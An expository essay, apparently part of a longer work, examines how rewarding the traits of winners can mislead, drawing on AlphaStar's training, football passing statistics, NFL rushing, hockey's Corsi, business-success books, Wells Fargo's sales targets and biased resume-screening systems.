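Vinyals and colleagues wanted their agent to keep trying strategies that take a long time to pay off. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. If it is rewarded only for winning, it may give up on aircraft before it learns how effective they are.

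The researchers removed the human games in stages to see how much those games mattered. The ratings use the Elo scale, where a program that never acts is rated 0.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| Also a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| Also human strategies to follow, with rewards for following them | 1,540 |

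Without human games, the agent was weaker than the built-in "Very Easy" opponent, rated 418. The final step added 140 points, which on this scale means winning about 64% of games against the previous version. That gain can't be credited entirely to the reward, because the same step also gave the agent information about which strategy to follow. The penalty for departing from human play added 380 points.

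These experiments used one map, one match-up and much less training than the full system, so they don't show that an agent could never learn StarCraft without human games. The full system reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players, while imitation alone had put it above 84%.

### What separates stronger StarCraft players from weaker ones?

StarCraft players often judge each other by their actions per minute. Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, to keep its speed comparable to a human's. Tightening the limit made it much weaker, but surprisingly, loosening it also made it weaker. The researchers suggest that the agent may have perfected small manoeuvres instead of learning a range of strategies.

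Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, studied how stronger human players differ from weaker ones. They analysed one recorded game from each of 3,360 players, ranging from Bronze, the lowest league, to professionals. They then trained models to distinguish players two leagues apart and checked which of 15 measures the models relied on. Twelve measures were useful in at least one of the five comparisons, but only six were useful in all five.

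The measure that best distinguished players depended on their level. The delay between looking at a new part of the map and acting there was the most informative for telling Gold players from Diamond players, but actions per minute mattered more than that delay for telling Diamond players from professionals. The rate of producing workers, the units that gather resources, helped to distinguish players in the lower leagues but not Diamond players from professionals. Thompson and colleagues think that by Diamond level, players produce workers automatically and can attend to other things.

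Comparing only the best players with the worst can hide which skills separate players at the levels in between. When the researchers compared Bronze players with professionals, using keyboard shortcuts to select units looked clearly more important than the delay before acting. But the delay was more important in all four comparisons within the range from Bronze to Masters. A reward based on what separates experts from beginners may therefore suit neither beginners nor intermediate players, because both need to learn something else next.

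The study was observational, so it can't show that any of these measures makes players better. The evidence on professionals is more limited because it comes from only 55 tournament games. In the last comparison, calling everyone a Diamond player would correctly label 93.6% of players, and using the measures raised this only to 96.8%.

Huang (2017) found that top players warm up at the start of a match by selecting and re-selecting groups of units in "a meaningless cycle". This may help them get ready, but rewarding actions per minute would teach an agent to do it all the time. AlphaStar's results are a partial check on whether speed improves play. Extra speed didn't guarantee better play, but raising a speed limit isn't the same as rewarding speed, and AlphaStar doesn't learn as people do.

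### What can agents learn without human games?

In some games, agents don't need to learn from the habits of good players. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without using any human games, and became better than any human. But these games are short, and their rules are simple enough for a program to search through possible moves before choosing one.

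StarCraft is much harder to learn this way. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) counts up to 10^26 possible actions at each step, and the agent takes thousands of steps before it finds out whether it has won. DeepMind thought there was "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

An agent that plays only against itself can also cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. It learns to beat its current strategy, then the new one, and eventually returns to the first. Kurach and colleagues saw a related problem in simulated football. They trained agent A against the built-in opponent, which it beat by an average of 4.25 goals, and then trained agent B against A. Agent B beat A by an average of 11.93 goals but lost to the built-in opponent by 0.27. AlphaStar's designers addressed this by training a league of agents, some of which were trained only to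 find weaknesses in the main ones.

OpenAI Five used almost no data from human games, only statistics on which items players usually buy. Its designers instead put their knowledge into the reward. Later football agents also combined self-play with other help. Song and colleagues report that TiZero beat the strongest built-in opponent at full eleven-a-side football by training through self-play on a planned series of tasks. Another team's agent beat the same opponent after learning from scratch with a complex reward function.

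Human habits can help an agent get started but leave out much of what is possible. Diego Schwimer, a professional StarCraft player, called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual" and said it made him question how many of the game's possibilities professionals had explored.

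## What happened when sports teams pursued the statistics of winners?

Researchers can change a game-playing agent's reward and retrain it, but sports teams can't replay a season, so coaches and analysts mostly study what winning teams did in past matches. Association football, American football and ice hockey each have a well-known case in which a statistic correlated with success and people advised teams to pursue it. The mistake was different in each case, and some people still defend each statistic.

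### Short passing moves in association football

Charles Reep, a Royal Air Force accountant, started recording football matches by hand in 1950. He counted the passes a team completed in each *move* (a spell with the ball) and noted how the move ended. Seven out of nine goals came from moves of three passes or fewer, according to the BBC's *Charles Reep*. Reep favoured *direct* football, which sends the ball forward quickly with long passes, over *possession* football, which builds attacks from many short ones.

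Get Goalside's *Analytics is older than you think* (2021) quotes the best-known objection, from the football writer Jonathan Wilson. On Wilson's reading of Reep's figures, roughly 80% of goals came from moves of three passes or fewer, but 91.5% of all moves were that short. If 1,000 moves produce 10 goals, the 915 short moves produce 8 of them and the 85 longer moves produce 2. A longer move is then about 2.7 times as likely to end in a goal as a short one. The argument for short moves therefore did not account for how common they were.

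Mike Hughes and Ian Franks made the same correction in 2005, using matches from the 1990 and 1994 World Cups. They divided the goals from moves of each length by the number of such moves, and found that longer moves produced more goals and shots, but that a higher share of the shots from direct play became goals. In the 1990 tournament, longer moves scored more often for the successful teams, but neither style had a clear advantage for the unsuccessful ones. A weak team that copied the winners' long moves might therefore have gained nothing.

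### Are short moves the same as direct football?

Pollard, Reep's former co-author, defends him in *Invalid Interpretation of Passing Sequence Data to Assess Team Performance in Football* (2019). He mainly argues that a team trying to build a long move usually loses the ball before completing it. In the World Cup matches, fewer than 20% of moves reached five passes, although most of the teams were playing some version of possession football. The short moves therefore include many failed long ones.

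In an invented example, one team always tries to build long moves of at least four passes, and completes 70% of its passes. It completes four in a row only 24% of the time, so 76 of every 100 moves count as short. It scores from 2% of its long moves and none of its short ones, or about 0.5 goals per 100 moves. A second team plays direct football, never makes more than three passes, and scores 1 goal per 100 moves. If both teams make the same number of moves, long moves are 3.5 times as likely as short ones to produce a goal in their pooled records, even though the direct team scores about twice as often.

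Counting moves by length selects on the outcome, since a five-pass move has by definition survived its first four passes. Wilson's correction accounts for the base rate but still compares attempts that survived with a mixture of all other attempts.

A better comparison starts from what a team tries to do. Pollard says that Reep did this by asking what a team with the ball in a given position should do next. In 1997 they published a measure called *yield*, the number of goals a team can expect to score from 1,000 uses of a tactic, minus the number it can expect to concede. Long forward passes towards the attacking third of the field had a yield of 23.1, compared with 11.1 for approaches using only short passes. Pollard describes the short-pass approach as a sequence of "attempted" short passes, so failed attempts appear to count against it.

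This is better evidence for direct football than the share of goals from short moves, but Get Goalside notes that the samples may be quite small. Teams also probably choose to play long passes more often when there is space behind the defence, so the space could explain both the pass and the goal.

Pollard's claim that Reep's style had nothing to do with the length of moves is also hard to reconcile with Reep's own words. "Not more than three passes," he told the BBC in 1993, as quoted by Paine and Sykes (2016), *How One Man's Bad Math Helped Ruin Decades Of English Soccer*. Whatever his private reasoning, he was recommending short moves themselves, and he said that a team that kept to this limit would have a much higher chance of winning.

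### What newer football data show

Later studies also found that longer moves produced goals more often, though the difference was smaller than Wilson's figures suggest. In *Reep Revisited*, Laidig examined 264,862 possessions from the top North American league between 2015 and 2018. Moves of three passes or fewer made up 52% of possessions and produced just under 49% of goals, so longer moves led to goals only about 15% more often. The gap was wider in Australia, where *Passing and goal scoring characteristics in Australian A-League football* reports 13 goals per 1,000 possessions for moves of five or more passes, against 6 for shorter ones. Both comparisons have the problem Pollard identified.

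Laidig also found that possessions starting in the attacking third were about four times as likely to produce a goal as those starting in the defensive third. For possessions starting in the centre of the field, just inside the attacking third, the number of passes had no clear relationship with scoring. A team that wins the ball near the opponent's goal needs few passes and has a good chance of scoring, so a coach who rewarded short moves would be rewarding a side effect of winning the ball there.

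Studies that classify attacks by style tend to find direct play more effective. *Styles of Play in Elite Development Soccer* (Smith, 2025) examined 8,249 possessions in an English league for young professionals and found that counterattacks led to goals 3.7% of the time and elaborate attacks 1.24%. But a counterattack usually meets a defence that is out of position, and a team can't choose to counterattack against one that is already in place.

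Taha and Orlov (2025), in *More direct attacks increase likelihood of goals*, measured directness without relying on pass counts. They divided the distance the ball travelled along a straight line to the goal by its total distance travelled. Across 128 World Cup matches, shots were more likely to become goals when the attack had been more direct. Their conclusion that teams must attack more directly to score more goals is stronger than this result supports, because the analysis of goals covered only the 2,878 possessions that ended in a shot, and directness had a mixed effect on getting a shot. The study also left out possessions with a single event, so a long ball hit straight to an opponent on the first touch didn't count as a failure.

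A quick attack can include many passes. In *Greater numbers of passes and shorter possession durations*, Taha and Ali (2023) studied possessions that the French, German and Spanish teams began in their own defensive zone at three World Cups. They report that goals were more likely with more passes and with less time on the ball. A designer who rewarded few passes to get quick attacks would have chosen a poor proxy for speed.

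The success of Barcelona and Spain from the late 2000s gave people a reason to copy the opposite trait, keeping the ball. Taha and Orlov describe a study by Collett in which teams with more possession earned more points in Europe's top leagues, but the relationship was much weaker without the elite teams. Pollard adds that after Collett allowed for team quality and home advantage, more possession was associated with worse results. Good players can both keep the ball and win matches, so their skill probably explains much of the original correlation.

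Neither the argument from goal shares nor the usual correction to it shows whether direct or possession football is better. Direct football may still be more efficient in some situations, and the evidence for that comes from comparing tactics rather than counting passes.

### How much did Reep influence English football?

Paine and Sykes hold Reep partly responsible for decades of poor English football. In their account, his ideas reached the top of the English game through Graham Taylor, who managed England in the early 1990s, and Charles Hughes, the Football Association's director of coaching. Both believed in long forward passes, and Reep's numbers seemed to support that belief.

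Reep began advising Brentford in 1951, when the club had won 9 of its 29 league games that season. It won 9 of the remaining 13. The BBC treats this as an early success, but struggling teams that ask for help often improve anyway, and 13 games is a short run. He then advised Wolverhampton Wanderers, who became English champions in 1954. Get Goalside points out that their manager, Stan Cullis, already believed in the long ball.

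Two clubs with a direct style succeeded in the 1980s. Watford finished second in the top division in 1982–83, and Wimbledon finished sixth in 1986–87. Reep wasn't directly involved with either club. Nutmeg's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2018), a sympathetic account by a journalist who had published Reep's articles, says that two of his pupils analysed matches for them. Reep also fell out with Hughes, who used his findings without permission.

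Get Goalside concludes that later writers have massively overstated Reep's influence. English coaches liked direct football before he gave them figures for it, and throughout this period they could see Liverpool winning titles with a passing game. The claim that his figures misled English football is also hard to reconcile with what happened in 1993, when England lost 2–0 in Norway and went on to miss the World Cup. Norway's manager had consulted Reep and played a version of his style.

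### Running the ball in American football

In American football, a team can advance by running with the ball, called *rushing*, or by passing it. Commentators often say that the team that controls the running game wins. In the 2003 and 2004 seasons of the National Football League (NFL), teams with a player who ran for at least 100 yards won 75% of their games, while teams with a player who passed for 300 yards won 46%. According to the website Football Perspective, teams with more rushing yards than their opponents have won 72.9% of games since 1950.

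Much of this is reverse causation, since teams that are ahead run to use up the clock. Teams that are behind pass, because passes can gain more ground quickly and an incomplete pass stops the clock. The table gives average yards for the 227 games in the 2005 season that had a half-time leader and no overtime.

| | Rushing, team ahead at half-time | Rushing, team behind | Passing, team ahead at half-time | Passing, team behind |
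| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half | 66 | 47 | 126 | 92 |
| Second half | 67 | 42 | 85 | 124 |
| Whole game | 133 | 89 | 211 | 216 |

The leading teams gained 34 more passing yards than their opponents in the first half but 39 fewer in the second, so their passing advantage disappears from the full-game totals. Their rushing advantage grew only from 19 yards to 25. The full-game totals are therefore misleading mainly because they hide how well the leaders passed in the first half.

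A statistical model of the season's 256 regular games gave opposite results for full-game and first-half figures. With full-game figures, each extra 10 yards of rushing advantage was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of winning, and passing had no significant effect. When the model used first-half figures instead, rushing had no significant effect, while each extra 10 yards of passing advantage was associated with a 2.6-point higher chance of winning. The model also controlled for turnovers, penalties and which teams were playing.

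Rushing may still have had an effect, despite the finding of "no significant effect." The first-half estimate for rushing was 1.3 points per 10 yards, half the estimate for passing, and a gap of that size in a single season could easily be chance. The data give good reason to doubt that rushing matters more than passing, but they are only weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

Using first-half figures removes much of the reverse causation but not all of it, because a team that takes a big lead in the first quarter may start to protect it in the second. Common causes also remain. The model accounts for how good a team is over the season, but not for an injury to the opponent's best defender that day, which could help the team both to pass and to win.

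Another problem is that a coach can choose plays but not how many yards they gain. Teams with a large passing advantage have passed well, and calling more passes won't necessarily produce the same yards. Opponents can prepare for passes if they expect one on every play, so a good running game may be part of what makes the passing work. Rewarding first-half passing yards would be better than rewarding full-game rushing yards, but the designer still wouldn't know what causes the trait being rewarded.

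Football Perspective also examined 2,085 games in which a team trailed after three quarters and still won. These winners had more rushing yards than their opponents only 54% of the time. Both sides averaged 3.98 yards per run, so the winners' slightly higher totals came from running more often. The comparison is imperfect because a team that trails for most of a game usually has less reason to run. Still, the result fits the idea that leading causes much of the running.

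Running late in a game may also help a team hold its lead, which is the best defence of the old advice. But a team rewarded for rushing yards at all times would have a reason to run even when it was losing and short of time, which would hurt its chances.

### Shot attempts in ice hockey

Hockey analysts started with a better statistic, because it measured something that plausibly helps teams win. *Corsi* counts every shot attempt, including those that miss the net or that defenders block. Analysts usually report it as a team's share of all the attempts in its games made while both sides have their full number of players.

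The National Hockey League (NHL) didn't measure how long each team had the puck, so analysts used shot attempts as a proxy for possession, which they believed won games. Attempts also provide far more data than goals, since teams take about ten shots for each goal. For some years, leading the league in share of shot attempts, known as Corsi share, was a better sign of playoff success than finishing first in the standings. *How Analytics is Changing Ice Hockey* (Johansson, Wilderoth and Sattari, 2022) scored playoff results from 1 point for going out in the first round to 5 for winning the championship. From 2007–08 to 2014–15, the team with the best Corsi share in the regular season averaged 3.25 points, compared with 2.75 for the team that finished first in the standings.

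In the summer of 2014, several teams made prominent hires in analytics. An article in Wharton Magazine in early 2016 asked whether this had begun to weaken the link between shot attempts and winning. Before teams knew about the link, nobody had chosen players or tactics to increase shot attempts. Once they knew, they might overvalue attempts and make them a worse predictor of winning, which would be a case of Goodhart's law.

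The article compared each team's share of attempts with its points per game, season by season. In 2015–16 the relationship was weaker and noisier than before, and for the first time in eight seasons it wasn't significant at the 5% level. But teams had played only 51 to 56 of their 82 games, and the results were not much worse than those for 2012–13, when a labour dispute cut the season to 48 games. The article concluded that adoption may have reduced the statistic's value.

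The rest of the 2015–16 season didn't restore the link. An independent researcher, Found, analyzed the full season and reported that a model based on the difference between shots taken and allowed was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), while one based on goals was. The comparison puts shots at a disadvantage, because goals decide games and will always track results in the same season, whereas analysts use shots to judge how a team is likely to do in future.

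TSN's *Has team Corsi lost its predictive nature* found that the correlation between Corsi share and winning rebounded the next season, 2016–17, to its strongest since 2009–10. If adoption had destroyed the link, the correlation should have stayed weak. The 2016 warning was reasonable, but the previous season's weak correlation was probably mostly noise.

If every team learns to take more shots, the differences between teams shrink, and this restriction of range can also lower the correlation with winning. A designer could easily mistake this effect for Goodhart's law. In TSN's figures, teams were unusually close together in Corsi share in 2016–17, yet the correlation with winning was strong. TSN saw little connection from year to year between how much teams differed in Corsi share and how strong the correlation was.

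### Did players pad their numbers?

The obvious way to game Corsi is to shoot from anywhere. Barry Trotz, then coach of the Washington Capitals, complained that an opponent could make a poor play near the middle of the rink, shoot, and lose the puck, and all five Washington skaters would get a minus for it.

Russian Machine Never Breaks' *No, players cannot 'game' Corsi* replies that the trick doesn't work for long, because a hopeless shot usually gives the puck to the opponents, whose own shots lower the share again. To keep a good share over many games, players have to enter the attacking zone with the puck, win rebounds and disrupt the other team's attacks, all of which also help to win. In the language of strategic classification, improving takes less effort than gaming. The article gives no data on how often players pad their numbers, so it offers only a reason to expect padding to be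 rare.

In 2021 Duncan Keith, a defenseman for the Chicago Blackhawks, joked about maximising his Corsi statistic. The Chicago Sun-Times wrote that he might be the first NHL player to suggest, even in fun, that it could affect decisions on the ice.

A more likely problem is that teams take slightly worse shots without anyone trying to cheat. Johansson and colleagues think this happened, and describe a "Corsi era" in which teams pursued the number of shots, followed by an era in which they pursued quality. Their figures fit this only loosely. Shot attempts per team rose from 50.5 per 60 minutes in 2007–08 to 55.0 in 2010–11, before most teams had hired analysts. They then stayed level until 2015–16 and rose to 57.4 by 2017–18, after the Corsi era had supposedly ended.

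Swedish teams seem to have responded to the same statistic differently. Between 2015–16 and 2019–20, shot attempts in the top Swedish league fell from 50.7 to 48.6 per 60 minutes, and more teams focused on allowing fewer shots. A team can raise its share of shot attempts by attacking more or defending better, so rewarding that share doesn't determine which style a team will adopt.

### From shot attempts to expected goals

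Corsi counts a long-range shot and an open chance in front of the net as one attempt each. *Expected goals* weights each shot by its probability of scoring, which a model estimates from past shots using features such as distance. If the long shot has a 1% chance of scoring and the close one a 20% chance, they add 0.01 and 0.2 to the total. This removes most of the reward for taking poor shots just to raise the count. Pollard and Reep had used a similar method for football in their 1997 paper, with factors that included distance, angle and how close the defenders were.

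HockeyStats' *Expected goals* dates hockey's first expected-goals model to 2004 and the measure's popularity to a version published in October 2015. Expected goals have since replaced Corsi as the usual measure for judging teams and players. Johansson and colleagues found that NHL shots now come from closer to the goal. In the five seasons from 2015–16, the best team by expected goals averaged 2.80 on their playoff scale, up from 2.00 before, while the average for the best team by Corsi fell from 3.25 to 1.20.

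That reversal rests on little data, since each of the later averages comes from only five playoff runs. One more championship for a leading Corsi team would have raised the Corsi average by up to a full point. TSN's regular-season data, which cover every team, showed a strong link for Corsi in one of those five seasons. The better reason to prefer expected goals is that they measure something closer to the true objective.

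Opponents can adapt to any style of attack, and the way a league records statistics can change too. The share of even-strength NHL shot attempts that were on goal fell from 55.2% in 2021–22 to 46.6% in 2024–25, according to Hockey Analysis' *Are changes in NHL Shot Data Tracking hiding that teams are getting better at defending?* (2025). Blocked shots accounted for most of the early fall and missed shots for most of the later one, perhaps because shooters were aiming around defenders who had learned to block. But the NHL changed how it tracks shots in 2023–24, which may explain some of the fall.

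## What happened when companies turned the habits of top performers into targets?

Researchers looking for the traits of excellent companies rely heavily on what people wrote and said about them, and those people usually knew how well each company was doing. Sports analysts, by contrast, can count passes and shots from a recording, and the count doesn't depend on who won.

### Three searches for excellent companies

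For *In Search of Excellence* (1982), the consultants Tom Peters and Robert Waterman picked 43 outstanding American companies and listed eight practices they seemed to share, including "a bias for action" and staying close to the customer. Peters and Waterman didn't study any less successful companies for comparison, so they were selecting on the outcome.

Jim Collins and Jerry Porras of Stanford University tried to avoid this mistake in *Built to Last* (1994). They noted that a study of successful companies alone might find only traits that all companies share, such as having buildings. They narrowed 200 leading companies to 18 and paired each with a good but less outstanding company of similar age in the same industry, such as Boeing with McDonnell Douglas. The 18 seemed to have stronger values and cultures, bolder goals and more promotion from within.

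Collins, in *Good to Great* (2001), searched 1,435 large companies for ordinary ones that had become exceptional. Eleven had 15 years of roughly average stock returns followed by 15 years of returns at least three times the market's. Collins again used comparison companies, and he credited the change to humble but determined leaders, the right staff and a narrow focus. (In Denrell's model, focus is one of the risky practices that look good among survivors.)

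Luck could easily produce eleven such companies out of 1,435. Suppose every company matches the market on average, but luck moves its return up or down by about 25 percentage points in a typical year. After 15 years, about 5% of companies, or 75 of the 1,435, would be worth at least three times as much as the same money invested in the market. Collins's other conditions would exclude many of these, but a list of eleven could still look the same whether or not the companies had anything special in common.

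### How the chosen companies did afterwards

In *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, Rosenzweig (2007) followed the companies in the first two books for five years after each study ended. The table also includes a count from his book *The Halo Effect*, as reported in the magazine *CFO*. Some companies are missing because they lacked data.

| Book | Companies chosen | Beat the stock market | Profitability |
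| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *In Search of Excellence* | 43 | About a third | 5 rose, 30 fell |
| *Built to Last* | 18 | 8 of 17 | 5 rose, 11 fell, 1 unchanged |

The companies in *Good to Great* did little better. Wake Forest University's *Babcock professors scrutinize methodology in best-selling business book* reports that Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt found only one of the eleven kept up its superior stock returns by Collins's own measure, and none did after they adjusted for risk. They also criticised Collins for choosing the starting month of each company's rise after seeing the data, which makes a lucky run easier to find. Klein (2008), in a blog post also called *Good to Great*, quotes a separate study by Bruce Niendorf and Kristine Beck, who found that the eleven companies' long-term returns did not differ significantly from those of the average S&P 500 company. Filbeck, Gorman and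 colleagues (2010) reached a similar conclusion when they compared the eleven with other lists of admired companies.

McKinsey's *What happened to the world's "greatest" companies?* calculates what an investor would have earned by buying the companies in each book and holding them for a longer period, 15 or 20 years. All three portfolios beat the index, by between 1.5% and 2.6% (presumably per year), but almost all of that advantage came from Wal-Mart, Intel and Philip Morris. The typical company had only a 52% chance of beating the index. Eight beat it by more than 5%, while twice as many fell short by that much.

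Stock returns are a harsh test, because a share price already reflects what investors think of a company's management. A company could be better run than its rivals for decades and still give new investors only an average return. The profit figures don't have this problem. Rosenzweig acknowledges that some decline is normal for any group chosen at its peak, but he argues that this decline was too fast and too widespread for companies that had found the causes of lasting success. His argument is reasonable, though he doesn't calculate how much decline to expect from luck alone.

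### The halo effect

Rosenzweig mainly objects to how the researchers measured the traits. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the *halo effect*, the tendency to infer someone's specific qualities from a general impression of them. Rosenzweig argues that people judge companies the same way. Profits are concrete, while culture, leadership and customer focus are vague, so observers who know that profits are high tend to assume that the culture is good too.

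In February 2005, *Fortune* magazine ranked the computer maker Dell first among the world's most admired companies. Two years later its results had slumped. Commentators blamed complacency, hubris and a reluctance to change, though Dell had been expanding into printers, televisions and storage and was still finding new ways to cut costs. Rosenzweig thinks Dell's rivals had improved and that Dell itself had not obviously become worse.

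Barry Staw showed the effect more cleanly in an experiment. He told some groups they had performed well and others they had performed badly, although all had done about equally well. People who thought their group had succeeded remembered it as more cohesive, more open to change and better at communicating.

This creates a correlation that a comparison group can't remove. Suppose half of all companies have a strong culture, whether they succeed or fail, but journalists credit 80% of successful companies with one and only 30% of unsuccessful ones. A researcher who reads about both groups will find strong cultures more than two and a half times as often among the successes. Reading more articles doesn't help, because the articles share the same bias. Collins and Porras consulted more than 3,000 documents, and for *Good to Great* Collins's team read more than 6,000 articles.

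Success therefore affects the recorded trait, even if it has no effect on the trait itself. Some of the data for *Good to Great* avoid this problem, since turnover among top managers and share ownership by the board are matters of public record. The support desk's phone log avoids it too, because it records the same length for a call no matter who took it. But the manager's impression that his top five agents are "good with people" can be biased by their success, because he already knows they are his top five.

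Rosenzweig adds that a company's success depends on its rivals. A company can therefore meet every target it copied from the winners and still lose to them. In the 1990s, the retailer Kmart improved its inventory management, purchasing and logistics, but Wal-Mart and Target improved theirs faster, and Kmart went bankrupt in 2002.

### Collins's defence

Collins replies on his website that he claims only correlations, because nobody can run placebo-controlled trials on real companies. This is more modest than the "immutable laws" of performance that Rosenzweig quotes him as claiming. Economists have run randomised trials of some management practices, though not of what makes a company great.

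Collins also says that his team relied mainly on documents from the time, whose writers didn't know which companies would succeed. Later accounts credit Southwest Airlines with inventing its business model, for example, while documents from the late 1960s show that it largely copied Pacific Southwest Airlines. He admits that he himself always knew which companies had succeeded.

Using old documents protects against hindsight, but much less against the halo effect. A journalist writing about a company ten years into its rise doesn't know how it will end, but does know that profits are high. The people who admired Dell in 2005 didn't know what would happen to it either.

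In *What About Companies that Stumble?*, Collins responds to the later decline of some companies by comparing his principles to sleep, diet and exercise. If healthy people stop exercising and fall ill, exercise is still good for them. The logic is sound, but it relies on other evidence that exercise is good for people. To defend the principles this way, someone would need to show that the declining companies had abandoned them, using evidence that wasn't influenced by knowledge of the decline. When Time asked about Circuit City and Fannie Mae, two of the companies that fell, Collins said that the great companies that fell had moved from humble drive to arrogance. Commentators had said much the same about Dell.

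The principles may still be good advice, and Rosenzweig thinks that strong values and attention to customers probably help many companies. But the books don't provide good evidence of how much they help, so a board that tied pay to these principles would be guessing at their effect.

### Eight products per customer

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, chose a trait it could count: the number of products each customer had. A customer who has a current account and then picks the same bank for a mortgage and a credit card is probably happy with the bank, so this number can indicate a good relationship. The bank called *cross-selling*, or selling more products to existing customers, "the foundation of our business model", according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*. The bank said it started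 from what customers needed.

John Stumpf, the chief executive, told shareholders in 2010 that the goal was eight products per customer because eight "rhymed with great", as a member of the U.S. Senate recalled at a hearing. The average was almost six, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report*, and customers had complained in surveys the year before about constant requests to buy more. The bank's federal examiners wrote in September 2010 that they knew of no assessment of the risks of the goal, as the OCC's *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review* records. (The OCC is the federal regulator of national banks.)

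Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes how leaders of the retail bank set sales targets that grew every year and passed them down to regions, branches and individual employees. The leaders called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The bank ranked managers against each other in internal reports, and bankers had to sell a minimum number of products a day to qualify for a bonus. In January, when the targets were even higher, some bankers listed friends and relatives as prospects and held back December accounts to count them in the new year.

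The bank did track a measure of quality, the *funding rate*, which was the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial amount of money. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the sales targets became harder to meet. The rate recovered after 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of its targets and began to investigate sales practices more seriously, and it exceeded 95% by 2016. The fall and recovery suggest that the targets were driving the bad sales, although closer scrutiny probably contributed to the recovery.

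Staff found ways around the quality measure too. They moved a customer's money from one account into another, sometimes without permission, so that the second account looked funded. The bank called this "simulated funding". Some employees also changed customers' contact details, which stopped the bank from reaching them for satisfaction surveys that could have revealed the problem.

The bank also learned from its top performers, as this kind of scheme recommends. Pam Conboy took over the Arizona region in 2007 and moved it from last place to first in the sales rankings within two years. The head of the retail bank held her up as a model, sent other regional leaders to study her methods, and had her present them at a leadership conference in 2010. Her methods included morning meetings about the previous day's sales and several calls a day to check on branches. Witnesses told the investigators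 that Conboy or some of her subordinates also encouraged bankers to sell customers duplicate accounts they didn't need. Arizona later ranked third among the bank's regions for suspected simulated funding per employee.

The sales rankings didn't separate useful sales from useless ones, so Arizona, the region that best exploited the measure, looked like the best one to learn from. Some of Arizona's methods may still have worked, since the witnesses described good management as well as pressure.

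### How many accounts, and at what cost?

An outside firm reviewed more than 165 million accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016 and identified about 3.5 million, or roughly 2%, as potentially unauthorised (Wells Fargo, 2017). That count probably includes some accounts that customers had wanted, because the firm looked for suspicious patterns of use. It also leaves out the years before 2009, although the misconduct went back to at least 2002.

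Only about 190,000 of the suspect accounts incurred fees or charges, so the great majority raised the bank's product count without earning it a fee or improving its relationship with a customer.

The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations and agreed in 2016 to pay $185 million in fines. A class-action settlement cost another $142 million. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve criminal and civil investigations and admitted that it had harmed some customers' credit ratings and collected millions of dollars in fees and interest it had no right to. The board also took back or withheld more than $180 million from senior leaders.

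The directors concluded that the sales targets and the pressure to meet them were the root cause of the misconduct, whereas managers had mostly blamed dishonest individuals. Employees who had broken the rules cited that pressure more often than the bonuses, so cutting the bonuses while keeping the rankings might not have solved the problem. The bank abolished its product sales targets and in January 2017 introduced a bonus scheme based on customer service.

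### Do companies check that their measures matter?

Wells Fargo was an extreme case, but few companies seem to test whether the traits they reward lead to the results they want. Christopher Ittner and David Larcker studied more than 60 companies and surveyed 297 senior executives for *Coming Up Short on Nonfinancial Performance Measurement* (2003). In a summary of the article, the accounting professor James Martin writes that fewer than 30% of the companies surveyed had worked out how their non-financial measures, such as customer loyalty, were supposed to produce financial results. Only 23% had both built such a model and checked it. (Martin also writes that 21% of the companies with a model had checked it, which would be only about 6% of all companies, so the exact share is unclear.)

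Measures accumulate when companies don't check them, and one home finance company tracked nearly 300. Another company aimed for 100% customer satisfaction, then found that completely satisfied customers spent no more than those who were 80% satisfied. This is a mild version of the bend in the support desk's curve for questions.

Companies that had built and checked a model had a return on assets 2.95% higher than companies without one, and a return on equity 5.14% higher. Checking may well improve returns, but it is also a trait observed in successful companies, so the difference could have other causes. Well-run companies probably check more things and also make more money, and profitable ones can better afford the analysts.

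### Scoring applicants by resemblance to past successes

A company can also use the traits of successful people to choose new employees. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had spent several years building a program to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained the program on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. The program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for those terms but couldn't be sure that the program wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. The company said that its recruiters never used the program to evaluate candidates.

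The mistake resembles the one Reep made with short passing moves. If most applicants are men, most successful applicants will probably be men, even if women are just as good. Men may also have had an advantage in past hiring decisions, and a program that learns from those decisions will treat that advantage as evidence of merit. Deleting the word "women's" doesn't solve this, because many other details of a résumé correlate with gender.

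Audits of newer systems have also found bias, though its direction varies. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that match résumés to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that chat models often favoured Black and female candidates once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. Neither kind of model was trained on one employer's past hires, so these audits don't measure the fault in Amazon's tool. But they show that employers have to test a system for bias because they can't predict it from the design.

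### An assistant that learned from the best agents

The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied is the best evidence that a company can successfully use the habits of top performers. The firm, a large seller of business software, gave it to its support agents at different times. This *staggered rollout* let the researchers compare agents who already had the assistant with others who didn't. Suppose an agent solves 2.0 problems an hour before getting the assistant and 2.5 afterwards, while a colleague still waiting for it goes from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The estimated effect is 0.3 problems an hour, because the colleague's gain of 0.2 shows what would probably have happened anyway. The method assumes that both agents would have improved equally without the assistant, which is less certain than in a randomised trial.

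Less skilled and less experienced agents solved 30% more problems per hour with the assistant, compared with an average gain of 15% for all agents. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't.

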